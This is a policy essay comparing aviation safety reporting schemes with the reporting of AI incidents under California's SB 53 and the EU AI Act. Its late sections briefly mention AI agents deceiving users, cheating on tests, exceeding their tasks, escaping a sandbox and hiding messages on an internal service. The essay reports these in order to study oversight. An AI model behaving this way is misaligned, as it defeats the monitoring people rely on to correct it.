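Suppose an airline discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that its mechanics skipped a required check on three aircraft. It must stop flying them at once and notify the FAA by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. If the FAA accepts the notification on 10 March, the written report is normally due by 24 March. An airline that needs longer to design the fix can send an outline by then and the complete report by 9 April.

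In return, the FAA takes no action over the violation and protects the airline's information from public release. But if the FAA rejects the disclosure because it doesn't meet the conditions, it investigates and can use the entire report as evidence. It can also reject a disclosure it has already accepted if the airline doesn't carry out the fix. These rules discourage empty promises, but they also make it risky for an airline to come forward when it isn't sure its disclosure meets the conditions.

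### Reports from pilots and mechanics

Company managers can disclose only what they know, and they often depend on staff to tell them. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) sets out how employees of participating companies can report safety problems, including their own mistakes. A committee reviews each report. Its members are a company manager, an FAA inspector and an employee representative, usually from the union.

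The committee decides by consensus, which means every member can accept the decision, even if some would have preferred another. If the members cannot agree about a report of an apparent violation, the FAA's representative decides. Once the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the employee, though the employee may have to complete extra training. The employer also cannot use the report to discipline the employee.

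The committee excludes reports of reckless or intentional violations. It also excludes reports that appear to involve crime, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol or deliberate falsification, and the FAA can use all of the contents of these reports as evidence. For other excluded reports, the FAA can use basic facts such as the date and flight number to start its own investigation, but not the employee's account.

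The committee may also recommend that the company change its procedures. The company can decline, but the programme's manager must record the refusal and the reason. AI developers could benefit from a similar rule, because it leaves evidence of the warnings that managers considered and rejected.

An employee's report can reveal that the company broke a rule. The company can still make a voluntary disclosure, even though the FAA has already learned of the violation from the employee. Without this exception, a company would have a reason to discourage staff from reporting before its lawyers were ready.

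### Why NASA holds the most sensitive reports

Many pilots would still hesitate to confess to the agency that can suspend their licences. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) avoids this problem by sending reports to NASA, the US space agency, which has no power to punish pilots.

NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the system to the crash of TWA Flight 514 in December 1974. The crew misunderstood an air traffic control clearance, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

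NASA began taking reports in April 1976. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. They may call the reporter to clarify details. They then return the part of the form with the reporter's name on it, which serves as proof of filing. They also remove identifying information from their records and eventually destroy the original report.

That proof matters because a report can protect a pilot from punishment if the FAA learns of the violation from another source. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it does not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within 10 days, and the pilot had no violation in the previous five years. The waiver excludes crimes, accidents and cases that show a lack of competence.

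NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, so when its analysts see one, they send an alert, with identifying details removed, to an organisation that can. In 2023, for example, an alert about confusing taxiway markings led Los Angeles International Airport to enlarge and repaint a warning "X" and move it closer to the runway.

### Reports that the law requires

Voluntary programmes can fail when a company most wants to keep quiet, so aviation law also requires some reports. One rule, 14 CFR 21.3 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014), lists 13 kinds of occurrence, including engine failure, fires caused by a system fault, and the failure of more than one instrument that shows attitude, airspeed or altitude. A manufacturer must report a failure that caused one of these occurrences. It must also report a defect in a product that has left its quality system if the defect could cause one.

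This rule is broader than the American AI laws because it requires manufacturers to report potential harm. But a manufacturer has to report only what it "determines" has caused, or could cause, a listed occurrence, and the 24-hour deadline starts only once it has made that determination. The deadline still worked this way when ARSA (2023), the trade association for aircraft repair stations, quoted the rule in a training question.

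The FAA's guidance for airlines also rules out using its voluntary procedure for reports that section 21.3 requires. A company should not get leniency for a report it is already required to make.

EU Regulation 376/2014 gives companies less control over the classification. Pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and others have 72 hours to report listed occurrences that may represent a significant risk to aviation safety. Their organisation has 72 hours from learning of the occurrence to notify the authority. If the organisation finds an actual or potential risk, it must send preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days and should normally send final results within three months. Employers may not punish staff for what they report, except for wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

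The organisation includes a risk rating in its report. The authority reviews the rating, changes it if necessary and endorses it under a common European scheme. The scheme requires estimates of the worst likely accident if the event had escalated and of how close the event came to that accident, given the remaining safeguards. If two airliners nearly collide, the severity is that of a mid-air collision, even if nobody is hurt. The rating is higher if only a pilot's last-second turn kept them apart than if a controller and a collision-warning system could both still have intervened.

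| Scheme | Who reports | Who receives the report | What the reporter gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA voluntary disclosure | Airlines, repair stations and other regulated companies | FAA | No penalty, if the FAA accepts the report and the company completes the fix |
| Aviation Safety Action Program | Employees of participating companies | A committee of the company, employees and FAA | No FAA action or company discipline based on an accepted report |
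| ASRS | Anyone involved in aviation | NASA | No fine or suspension for an inadvertent violation, within limits |
| 14 CFR 21.3 | Manufacturers | FAA | Nothing, because the report is compulsory |
| EU Regulation 376/2014 | Staff and their organisations | The organisation, then the authority | Protection for staff, except in cases of serious misconduct |

### How many reports arrive, and what they achieve

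ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports in 50 years and now generally gets over 10,000 a month. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 246 reports. Most reports do not lead to an urgent warning, but they can still help, because NASA enters some of them in a public database that researchers can search for patterns.

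The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. Reports to ASRS fell by 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Even when flying is steady, a fall is hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) runs an employee reporting programme for smaller operators, and its members filed 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) lists seasonal weather, better safety and less willingness to report as possible explanations.

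Nobody has a good measure of how many accidents these programmes prevented, and NASA calls the number "unknowable". ASRS reports contributed to specific changes, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which limits crews to essential duties during critical phases of a flight. The Senate Commerce Committee cites an FAA figure that US commercial aviation deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95% in the 20 years before 2018. But aircraft, training and warning systems also improved over those decades, so the figure does not show how much voluntary reporting contributed. There is much better evidence that the programmes give regulators information they would otherwise lack.

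### How Southwest kept flying uninspected aircraft

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later ordered airlines to inspect older 737s regularly for cracks. On 14 March 2007 Southwest Airlines found that it had missed inspections on 46 aircraft, and the next day it told the FAA's principal maintenance inspector.

The aircraft should have stopped flying at once. Instead, the inspector encouraged Southwest to file a voluntary disclosure so that it could avoid a penalty, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008). The FAA accepted the disclosure on 19 March. Southwest stated that it was now complying with the order, meaning that it had inspected or grounded every affected aircraft.

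Southwest kept flying the aircraft after it first told the FAA about the missed inspections. Over the next eight days, they made 1,451 flights and carried an estimated 145,000 passengers. Several landed more than once at airports where mechanics could have inspected them. When Southwest did inspect the aircraft, it found cracks in five. Including the time before Southwest discovered the missed inspections, aircraft had flown in violation of the order for up to nine months.

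The FAA should have rejected the disclosure because Southwest had not stopped the violation immediately, as the conditions required. But one inspector had the power to accept and close it, and his manager did not know how serious it was. Southwest's compliance manager, who ran the airline's disclosure programme, had worked for that inspector at the FAA and joined Southwest within two weeks of leaving.

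Southwest had also violated four safety orders a total of eight times since December 2006. The FAA repeatedly accepted the airline's disclosures without checking whether the promised fixes dealt with the cause. The DOT Office of Inspector General concluded that the agency relied too heavily on self-disclosure and allowed "a pattern of excessive leniency".

Without Southwest's disclosure under the programme, the FAA might not have learned about the 46 aircraft, because its inspectors had not reviewed the airline's system for following safety orders since 1999. The failure came after the disclosure, when nobody independent checked that Southwest had done what it said.

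Two other FAA inspectors objected. After one of them raised concerns, the FAA removed him from his oversight duties for five months because of an anonymous complaint that was never substantiated. By April 2007, an internal review had found that the principal inspector had allowed the flights, but the FAA did not begin enforcement against Southwest until November. It proposed a fine of more than $10 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

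The watchdog recommended that a second official review each disclosure before the FAA accepts or closes it, and that inspectors check whether earlier fixes worked. Both safeguards are now in the FAA's circular. The FAA rejected a recommendation to rotate supervisory inspectors so that they would not become too close to any one airline.

The agency also struggled to find the right level of strictness. Within days of the criticism over Southwest, it was accused of harsh, legalistic enforcement that caused severe disruption, and an independent review followed (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008).

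### The reporting threshold that came from the airline

Southwest had a similar problem a decade later, despite better procedures. In February 2018 the airline disclosed that it had given pilots inaccurate data on an aircraft's weight and balance. The FAA was already investigating such errors because Southwest's pilots had been filing more safety reports.

Southwest and the FAA agreed that the airline would investigate any error over 300 pounds but report only those over 1,500 pounds (Department of Transportation, 2022). The 1,500-pound figure came from Southwest's own analysis, in which the airline concluded that smaller errors did not affect safety. FAA officials did not accept that data within 1,500 pounds were "accurate", but they still used the figure as the reporting threshold. FAA rules require accurate data but do not define "accurate".

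From March 2018 to July 2019, Southwest had more than 4,000 weight errors of 300 pounds or more. The FAA let the airline file repeated errors under a single disclosure, even though the violations had not stopped. One inspector told auditors that this reduced the local office's administrative work. AVweb's *DOT*, a summary of the audit, notes that the agency accepted Southwest's argument that the problems were "low safety risks".

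Southwest's data improved greatly after the auditors intervened, and its error rate has been below 0.5% since September 2020. The FAA had proposed a $3.92 million penalty for flights with inaccurate data. Southwest paid $200,000, and the FAA deferred the rest because of the improvements.

The employee programme had weaknesses too. The pilots' union pressed the review committee to accept every report, the company pressed it to close cases quickly, and the FAA's representative often gave in. The committee sometimes delayed difficult cases until a more lenient FAA inspector was available. It accepted reports about two accidents in 2019 that did not meet the programme's criteria. One of the accidents involved a failed landing that damaged both wings. The FAA's representative could overrule the others, but felt outnumbered and unsupported by managers.

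### The warning light that did not work on most 737 MAX aircraft

Boeing's 737 MAX has two sensors near its nose that measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensors disagree, an alert should appear in the cockpit. In 2017 Boeing engineers discovered that the software displayed the alert only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator. Levin and Beene (2020) report in *Lawmakers Rip Boeing and FAA for Roles in Flawed Max* that the alert did not work on 80% of MAX aircraft.

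Boeing reviewed the problem under its standard process and decided that it did not adversely affect safety or operation. Its statement, published in Runway Girl Network's *Press Statement*, attributes this decision to engineers, and AirlineRatings' *Boeing knew of 737 MAX indicator problem in 2017* adds that the company's leaders were not involved and did not learn of the problem until after the first crash. Boeing argued that the alert and the optional indicator provided "supplemental information only" and that pilots did not need either to fly safely (Insurance Journal (2019)). On that reasoning, the fix could wait for a later software update.

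On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing told the FAA about the alert only after both had issued warnings to airlines on 6 and 7 November, according to AIN's *Boeing describes why Max did not carry disagree alert* (2019). An FAA official put the delay at 13 months. In December a Boeing safety review board reconsidered the alert and confirmed the original decision.

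Boeing assessed whether pilots could fly safely without the alert. This reasoning had some basis, since the missing alert did not make the aircraft dive and the FAA later rated the problem as low risk. But the test was too narrow, because an automated system called MCAS depended on the same sensors. MCAS pushed the nose down if the angle of attack became too high. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* explains that MCAS used only one sensor at a time, and that in both MAX crashes a faulty reading made it push the nose down repeatedly. A disagreement between the sensors was therefore an early sign of a dangerous fault. Indonesian investigators cited the missing alert as a factor in the Lion Air crash, and a working alert might have helped mechanics find the bad sensor.

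Levin and Beene report that Boeing prepared a notice to airlines about the alert but never sent it, so some staff apparently thought the airlines should know. Staff can disagree about a finding even when their company gives outsiders a single, confident classification.

Section 21.3 probably did not require a report, because an angle-of-attack alert is not an attitude, airspeed or altitude instrument, and Boeing had not determined that the fault could cause any of the other listed occurrences. Boeing could still have disclosed the fault voluntarily under the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016), which covered manufacturers whose products did not comply with the rules. But a promise of leniency gives a company little reason to disclose a problem it has already decided is not serious.

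### How Boeing described MCAS

Besides failing to report the missing alert, Boeing shaped how regulators understood MCAS before they approved the aircraft. In 2013 employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system, while still calling it MCAS among themselves. The House Transportation Committee found that a Boeing employee authorised to do certification work on the FAA's behalf agreed to the plan.

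Boeing replied that it had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and had called it new. An international team of regulators found that the FAA knew about the system, but that disconnected groups had received fragmented information about it. A company can therefore disclose every important fact and still leave no one at the agency able to see the danger. An AI developer might do this by reporting a model's ability to evade monitoring in one document and its access to powerful tools in another.

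Boeing also withheld the result of a flight simulator test in which one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unexpected MCAS activation. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. According to Business Jet Traveler, the House committee said Boeing was not required to share this result, but called withholding it "inconceivable and inexcusable".

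### What Congress made manufacturers disclose

After a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. Section 105 amended the U.S. Code to require manufacturers of large airliners to tell the FAA how any system that controls the aircraft without a pilot's command works and how it can fail. They must also disclose any failure they anticipate would be hazardous or catastrophic, and any information they later discover that would materially change what they submitted.

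This duty clearly covers MCAS. It would probably cover the simulator result too, since that contradicted an assumption about how quickly pilots would react. The missing alert is a harder case because it did not control the aircraft and Boeing did not consider its absence hazardous. A manufacturer that reasoned the same way might still conclude it had nothing to disclose, unless its earlier submission had relied on the alert.

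The duty to update earlier submissions is the most useful part for AI because it requires the company to compare a finding with what it has already told the regulator, which is easier to check than a general opinion about safety. If a developer has told a regulator that its monitoring would catch an agent trying to leave its sandbox, a single undetected escape materially alters that statement, even if it harmed nobody.

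### What would work with only a few AI developers

AI developers would find ASRS the hardest part of this system to copy. One pilot's report is difficult to trace among the roughly 10,000 that arrive each month. If an AI engineer reported that hundreds of agents had used an internal package service as a message board, other people in the industry could probably guess which company it was, and the company could probably guess who had reported it. Removing enough detail to prevent this would also remove the information other developers need to check their own systems.

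An AI programme would have to protect people whose identity is known. The FAA's employee programme does this by restricting how the agency and the employer can use a report. An AI programme could also copy NASA's independence, since a separate body can keep a report from the enforcer even when that body knows who sent it. The body could also pass technical warnings between companies, as the Frontier Model Forum's voluntary sharing agreement is meant to do. This could prevent a repeat of what happened before the TWA crash.

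Leniency is harder to arrange for AI developers than for airlines. The FAA is the main safety regulator for US airlines, so its promise not to impose a penalty is valuable. An AI developer may face action from several state attorneys general, European regulators and its own investors. A promise from California would not stop the others from using the same report, so the developer would have good reason to doubt the value of any single agency's offer.

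Leniency also requires a violation. Most dangerous test results and near misses do not break any AI law, so developers gain nothing from a promise to waive penalties. The promise would be more useful for breaches of a developer's own safety framework, which SB 53 makes binding. Under a programme modelled on the FAA's, OpenAI could have reported an apparent violation before it released GPT-5.3-Codex and asked the state to interpret the disputed wording, without admitting that it had broken the law.

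The requirement to stop at once suits AI, because a developer can usually pause a test more cheaply than an airline can ground 46 aircraft. OpenAI's on-call staff would not have met this condition on 27 June 2026, when they let their agents' test continue. A developer would also need to show that it had fixed the cause, not just replaced the stolen credentials.

The problem at Southwest is more likely to recur in AI because there are so few companies. A regulator might assign the same two or three specialists to a developer for years, and that developer might be the obvious place for them to work next. The regulator would need a second official to review each decision, limits on staff moving between the regulator and the developer, and protection for staff who object. Rotating officials between developers is also worth adopting, despite the FAA's refusal to rotate its own, but it would be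 difficult if only a handful of officials understood the technology.

Voluntary disclosure would not have helped with the 737 MAX alert, because it begins only after a company has recognised a problem. The European aviation rule offers a better model for findings that a developer might sincerely misjudge. The developer would send the facts with its own severity rating, and the regulator could raise the rating. Because there are only a few frontier developers, a regulator could realistically examine each rating if the law required developers to send the findings.

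## Reporting too little and reporting too much

A regulator can correct a developer's severity rating only if it receives the finding and has time to read it. Penalties for failing to report lead companies to submit more findings, but a company that fears a penalty may submit more than the regulator can read properly. Economists have modelled both effects, mainly for dangerous products and money laundering. Their models help explain why a developer might not report a serious problem and still send reports about trivial ones.

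### What society gains and what the developer pays

For society, a report is worth making if

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the finding is serious, H is the harm a report could avert if it is, and C is the cost of handling the report, including the recipient's time. H counts only harm that somebody could still prevent. If the recipient can do nothing, a report has little value, however bad the problem is.

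A developer that considers only its own interests will report if

q × F > R

where q is the chance that someone discovers its silence and punishes it, F is the penalty, and R is everything that reporting costs the company, such as a penalty for the event itself, a delayed release and bad publicity.

The table applies both rules to two invented findings. In one, tests suggest a 2% chance that a new model could help someone carry out a major cyberattack. In the other, an engineer notices an odd log entry that almost certainly means nothing.

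| | Possible cyberattack ability | Odd log entry |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm averted (p × H) | 2% of $500 million = $10 million | 0.001% of $50 million = $500 |
| Cost of handling (C) | $50,000 | $2,000 |
| Best decision for society | Report | Do not report |
| Expected penalty for silence (q × F) | 10% of $1 million = $100,000 | 0.5% of $1 million = $5,000 |
| Cost to the developer of reporting (R) | $5 million, mostly from a delayed release | $500 in staff time |
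| Best decision for the developer | Stay silent | Report |

The developer gets both decisions wrong from society's point of view. It bears the cost of delaying its release, but other people would suffer most of the harm from a cyberattack. It pays only $500 of the $2,000 cost of handling the log entry, and the regulator pays the rest.

A developer would bear some of the harm itself, through lawsuits and lost customers. If it expected to bear a fifth of the harm, staying silent about the possible cyberattack ability would cost it another $2 million on average, which is still too little to change its decision. If it expected to bear none, the penalty for not reporting would have to exceed $50 million to make reporting worthwhile at a 10% chance of discovery.

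Nobody can estimate p or H precisely, but rough estimates are enough for many decisions. If a report about the cyberattack ability could avert only $5 million of harm, a hundredth of the original estimate, the expected benefit would be $100,000, still twice the handling cost.

California has reduced one deterrent to reporting by exempting critical safety incident reports from its public records law. Developers submit the reports through a confidential portal from Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Confidentiality does little to encourage reporting if the developer expects the report to delay a release.

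The developer's rule also assumes that someone at the company recognises the finding and weighs the consequences. OpenAI's staff may have done neither when they first saw their agents misbehave in May. A penalty cannot stop a tired engineer from misreading a log, but it can give the company a reason to pay for better monitoring and escalation.

### Whether a duty to report discourages testing

A developer can avoid having bad news to report by not looking for it. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled this choice for companies that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. A company must tell customers whatever it learns under mandatory disclosure, but under voluntary disclosure it can announce good news and withhold bad news. Customers then cannot tell whether a silent company found a danger or never tested.

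Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The company earns $64 million if customers know it is safe, $16 million if they know it is dangerous, and $36 million if they know only that the chances are even. A test costs $5 million.

- With mandatory disclosure, a company that tests earns an average of $40 million before paying for the test. That is only $4 million more than it would earn without testing, so it does not test.
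- With voluntary disclosure, a company that finds a danger can stay silent. If customers still think the chances are even, it earns $36 million instead of $16 million. Its average rises to $50 million, a gain of $14 million, so it tests.

As more companies test, customers grow more suspicious of silence, and testing becomes even more profitable. In this simple example, every company ends up testing, so customers can infer that a silent company got bad results. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, testing costs vary, so some companies never test, and companies that get bad results can still hide them by staying silent.

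More testing can help or harm society, depending on what the test costs. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the profits in the example imply that a test is worth $6 million to the company and its customers together. Society therefore gains from a $5 million test, which companies run only under the voluntary rule. If the test cost $8 million, companies would still run it under the voluntary rule, and society would lose $2 million each time. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better and found no simple condition for choosing between them.

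Two of their other results matter for AI. The first is that the two rules have the same effect if companies must compensate customers for all harm, even when the companies were not careless, because customers then do not need the information. This result is of little use for catastrophic AI risks, because a developer may be unable to pay for the damage. The second is that mandatory disclosure is clearly better if the government can perfectly regulate testing. In practice, regulators know too little to do this. American bicycle makers, for instance, must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

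Results differ in other models. In Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), voluntary disclosure leads to too much investigation, and mandatory disclosure is better for sellers. Porat (2017) notes that this result assumes buyers and sellers start out equally informed. If sellers already know more than buyers, as AI developers usually do, voluntary disclosure can be more efficient. *The enforcement of mandatory disclosure rules* (2018) adds fines for concealment and finds that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages companies from looking for information.

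Schweizer (2017), in *Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure*, concluded by contrast that when information directly benefits only the other party in a contract negotiation, the incentive to acquire it is weaker under voluntary disclosure than under mandatory disclosure. Many AI safety findings similarly benefit mainly outsiders, but the victims of an AI-assisted attack usually have no contract with the developer.

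These results come from theoretical models, which leave out some of the reasons AI developers have to test. A company that tests an AI system's hacking ability also learns whether it has a product that security firms will buy. Tests for deception have less commercial value, so a reporting duty is more likely to discourage them. SB 53 limits this risk by making large developers follow their published safety frameworks, but the developers decide what to promise in them. A legislature that widens the duty to report should therefore also set a minimum standard for testing.

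### Lighter penalties for developers that come forward

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, calculated that the penalty for confessing should equal the penalty for silence multiplied by the chance of getting caught, or be slightly less. If the penalty for silence is $1 million and the authorities catch one violator in ten, the penalty for confessing should be $100,000. A violator then has no reason to hide, and breaking the rule is no more attractive than before, because the expected penalty is still $100,000.

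The authorities save money because they do not have to investigate companies that confess. Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies break a rule, and each investigation costs $50,000. Investigating a tenth of them costs $5 million. If the 200 violators confess, investigating a tenth of the remaining 800 costs $4 million and deters violations just as well. Violators who dislike risk also benefit, since they pay a known amount instead of facing a chance of paying much more.

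When an AI developer confesses, the penalty may be its smallest cost. The company that found a possible cyberattack ability expected to lose $100,000 if it stayed silent and $5 million if it reported, because reporting would delay a release. It would not report even if the state waived the penalty completely, as the US aviation regulator offers to do for airlines. The state would have to increase the chance of discovery, raise the penalty for silence, or reduce the cost of reporting, for example by promising that a report will not by itself delay a release.

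Leniency would be more useful for late reports. Suppose a developer decides in March that a finding is not reportable, then realises in May that it was. By then the SB 53 deadline has passed, so the developer must admit a violation to correct its mistake. A fixed reduction in the penalty for correcting the mistake before anyone else discovers the problem would give the developer a reason to report.

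In Kaplow and Shavell's basic model, people know what they have done, and an investigation always reveals the truth. A developer that sincerely but wrongly concludes that a finding need not be reported would not respond to a lower penalty for self-reporting, because it believes it has nothing to confess.

### What silence can cost under current law

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, depending on severity. Failing to report an incident, making a prohibited false statement about risk, and failing to follow the company's own safety framework are separate violations, so a developer that did all three could face up to $3 million.

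All frontier developers must report incidents, but the penalty section applies only to large ones. A large developer has, by definition, more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Amendments had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Even the higher figure would not have made reporting worthwhile in the cyberattack example, because a 10% chance of paying $10 million is an expected penalty of only $1 million.

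EU penalties can be much larger. Article 101 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with annual turnover equivalent to $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion. A 1 in 240 chance of that maximum fine would have an expected cost of $5 million, the same as the cost of reporting. The incentive to report is probably weaker than this calculation suggests, because regulators rarely impose the maximum and a developer might dispute whether the Act covers a model it has never released.

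Developers that don't report an incident also risk more than statutory penalties. California took the view that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, but still sued the company under other laws. Concealing an incident could damage a company's reputation and give its investors grounds to sue. These risks probably influence large developers more than a $1 million penalty does, but they are hard to predict and depend on the incident becoming public.

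### Who is protected for speaking up

Whistleblowers increase q, the chance that someone discovers that the company did not report a finding. They are particularly valuable when the problem found causes no visible harm, because outsiders may have no other way to learn of it.

According to the Institute for Law & AI, SB 53 protects all employees when they report violations of the law, but only "covered employees" when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation. California's *Labor Code section 1107* defines covered employees as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The scope of this definition is unclear. A safety researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities should qualify, but an engineer who maintains the company's network and notices an agent using it without permission might not.

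Under California's Labor Code, a covered employee can take such a concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. This provision does not protect someone who goes to a journalist.

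The State Assembly's analysis shows that the same round of amendments that reduced the penalty also removed contractors from the protections. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late changes that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the law provides no compensatory or punitive damages, and its ambiguities will make lawsuits long and expensive. An employee with a well-paid job at an AI company therefore takes a considerable risk by speaking up.

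The EU protects a wider group, including contractors and former staff, because Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. But the directive mainly covers reports of breaches, so it may not protect someone who reports a dangerous finding that the company had no duty to disclose.

Governments could also pay whistleblowers. *Money Laundering and Whistleblowers* (Spagnolo and Nyreröd, 2021) proposes rewards for bank employees, funded by fines and recovered assets. Such rewards would work poorly under SB 53, because its penalties are low and an unreported test result leaves no stolen assets to recover. A whistleblower who received a fifth of a $1 million penalty would get $200,000, which may not compensate for losing a career in AI.

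### How reports lose their value

Higher penalties for failing to report would lead to more reports, but they can also make those reports useless. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, Takáts (2006) showed how this can happen with money laundering. US banks must file suspicious activity reports about transactions that might involve crime. The government can fine a bank for missing money laundering, but not for reporting an innocent customer. In 2004 the *Wall Street Journal* described how a bank wrongly reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate.

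In Takáts's model, a bank can check a transaction to get an imperfect signal of whether it is criminal. A short report cannot convey everything the bank knows, so the government learns mainly from the bank's decision to file one. If the fine for failing to report a criminal transaction is too low, the bank does not check transactions. If the fine is too high, the bank reports every transaction, and its reports no longer help the government decide what to investigate.

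The same model can describe a developer with 1,000 findings, 10 of them serious. Suppose its staff correctly classify 90% of the serious findings and 90% of the others. They forward 9 of the 10 serious findings and 99 of the other 990, or 108 in all. Because serious findings are rare, only 1 in 12 of those forwarded is serious, even though the staff are quite accurate. Of the 892 findings they hold back, 1 is serious.

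Whether the developer also sends those 892 depends on the fine. Suppose each report costs it $1,000, and there is a 20% chance that the government discovers a serious finding it did not report. The developer saves money by reporting everything if

fine > cost of a report ÷ (chance that a held-back finding is serious × chance of discovery)

which is $1,000 ÷ (1/892 × 20%), or about $4.5 million. If checking each finding costs $100, the fine must also be at least about $116,000 to make checking worthwhile. Between these figures, the developer checks its findings and sends only the 108 that look serious.

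### The cost of attention

A regulator could ask for a stricter or looser check. The table compares the 108 reports with two alternatives.

| What the developer sends | Reports | Serious findings sent | Serious findings missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 10 | 0 |
| Findings that pass the original check | 108 | 9 | 1 |
| Findings that pass a stricter check, which lets through 1% of the others | 16 | 6 | 4 |

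If each report costs $2,000 to handle, replacing the stricter check with the original one costs $184,000 and catches three more serious findings, at about $61,000 each. Sending everything costs almost $1.8 million more and catches one more serious finding. Even that could be worth paying if that finding might lead to tens of millions of dollars in damage.

But a regulator cannot immediately hire more specialists, even if it has the money. Suppose its specialists can carefully read only 200 reports. If it receives 108, they can read them all and see nine serious findings. If it receives 1,000 and has no way to rank them, they will see two on average. The additional reports contain one more serious finding but cause the regulator to miss about seven that it would otherwise have seen. A rule that counts only the cost of handling each report leaves out these missed findings.

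Takáts suggested three remedies: lower fines, a period without fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. A fee makes the bank pay for the attention its report takes from other reports, and the government can return the money to the industry so the total burden does not rise. A fee would be a bad idea for AI incidents for now, because developers already have strong reasons not to report. Requiring a short explanation of why each finding matters would discourage careless reports without charging for important ones.

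The model also implies that fines should fall as the harm from money laundering rises, because greater harm leads the government to investigate more, which already makes silence riskier for banks. But the model assumes banks report honestly on other people's crimes. An AI developer reports on its own AI system and may profit from hiding a problem, so it also needs to be deterred from doing so. It would make sense to reserve large penalties for developers that knowingly hide a finding or give it a false rating, and to be lenient when staff recorded a reasonable judgement that later proved wrong.

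### What happened with bank reports

American data to 2004 fit Takáts's prediction. In 2002, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the US agency that receives the reports, began fining banks for failing to file. Its fines grew from $0.1 million that year to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and similar institutions rose by an average of about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. The agency complained that banks were filing reports regardless of how suspicious a transaction was.

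These figures cannot show that excess reports caused the fall in prosecutions. Law enforcement changed in many ways after the September 2001 attacks, and investigators can use a report without prosecuting anyone for money laundering. Takáts described the evidence as scattered and offered the policy ideas as suggestions.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found that after countries let banks judge risk for themselves, most received more reports of lower quality, but the Netherlands did not. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to file more, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

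The Italian result is encouraging for AI regulation because inspectors can look at the findings a company didn't report as well as those it did. A fine for not reporting gives a company a reason to report any finding it is unsure about. An inspection can also show the company which findings it misjudged.

### How many reports AI developers might send

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the best public collection of AI agent misbehaviour, lists only 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intentions. METR gathered them for a risk assessment it published in May 2026, to which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed models and private information.

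The four companies shared only two of the 44 incidents, both anonymously. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. This difference probably reflects how much each company publishes more than how its models behave.

The total also depends heavily on what counts as an incident. METR's own tests produced more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating, but it included only the most interesting ones. It left out tests designed to elicit misbehaviour and warned that companies might have missed or withheld much more severe incidents. Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both deception and going beyond the task, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. A reporting rule would produce few reports if it covered only cases like those five, but might produce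 thousands if it covered every attempt to cheat.

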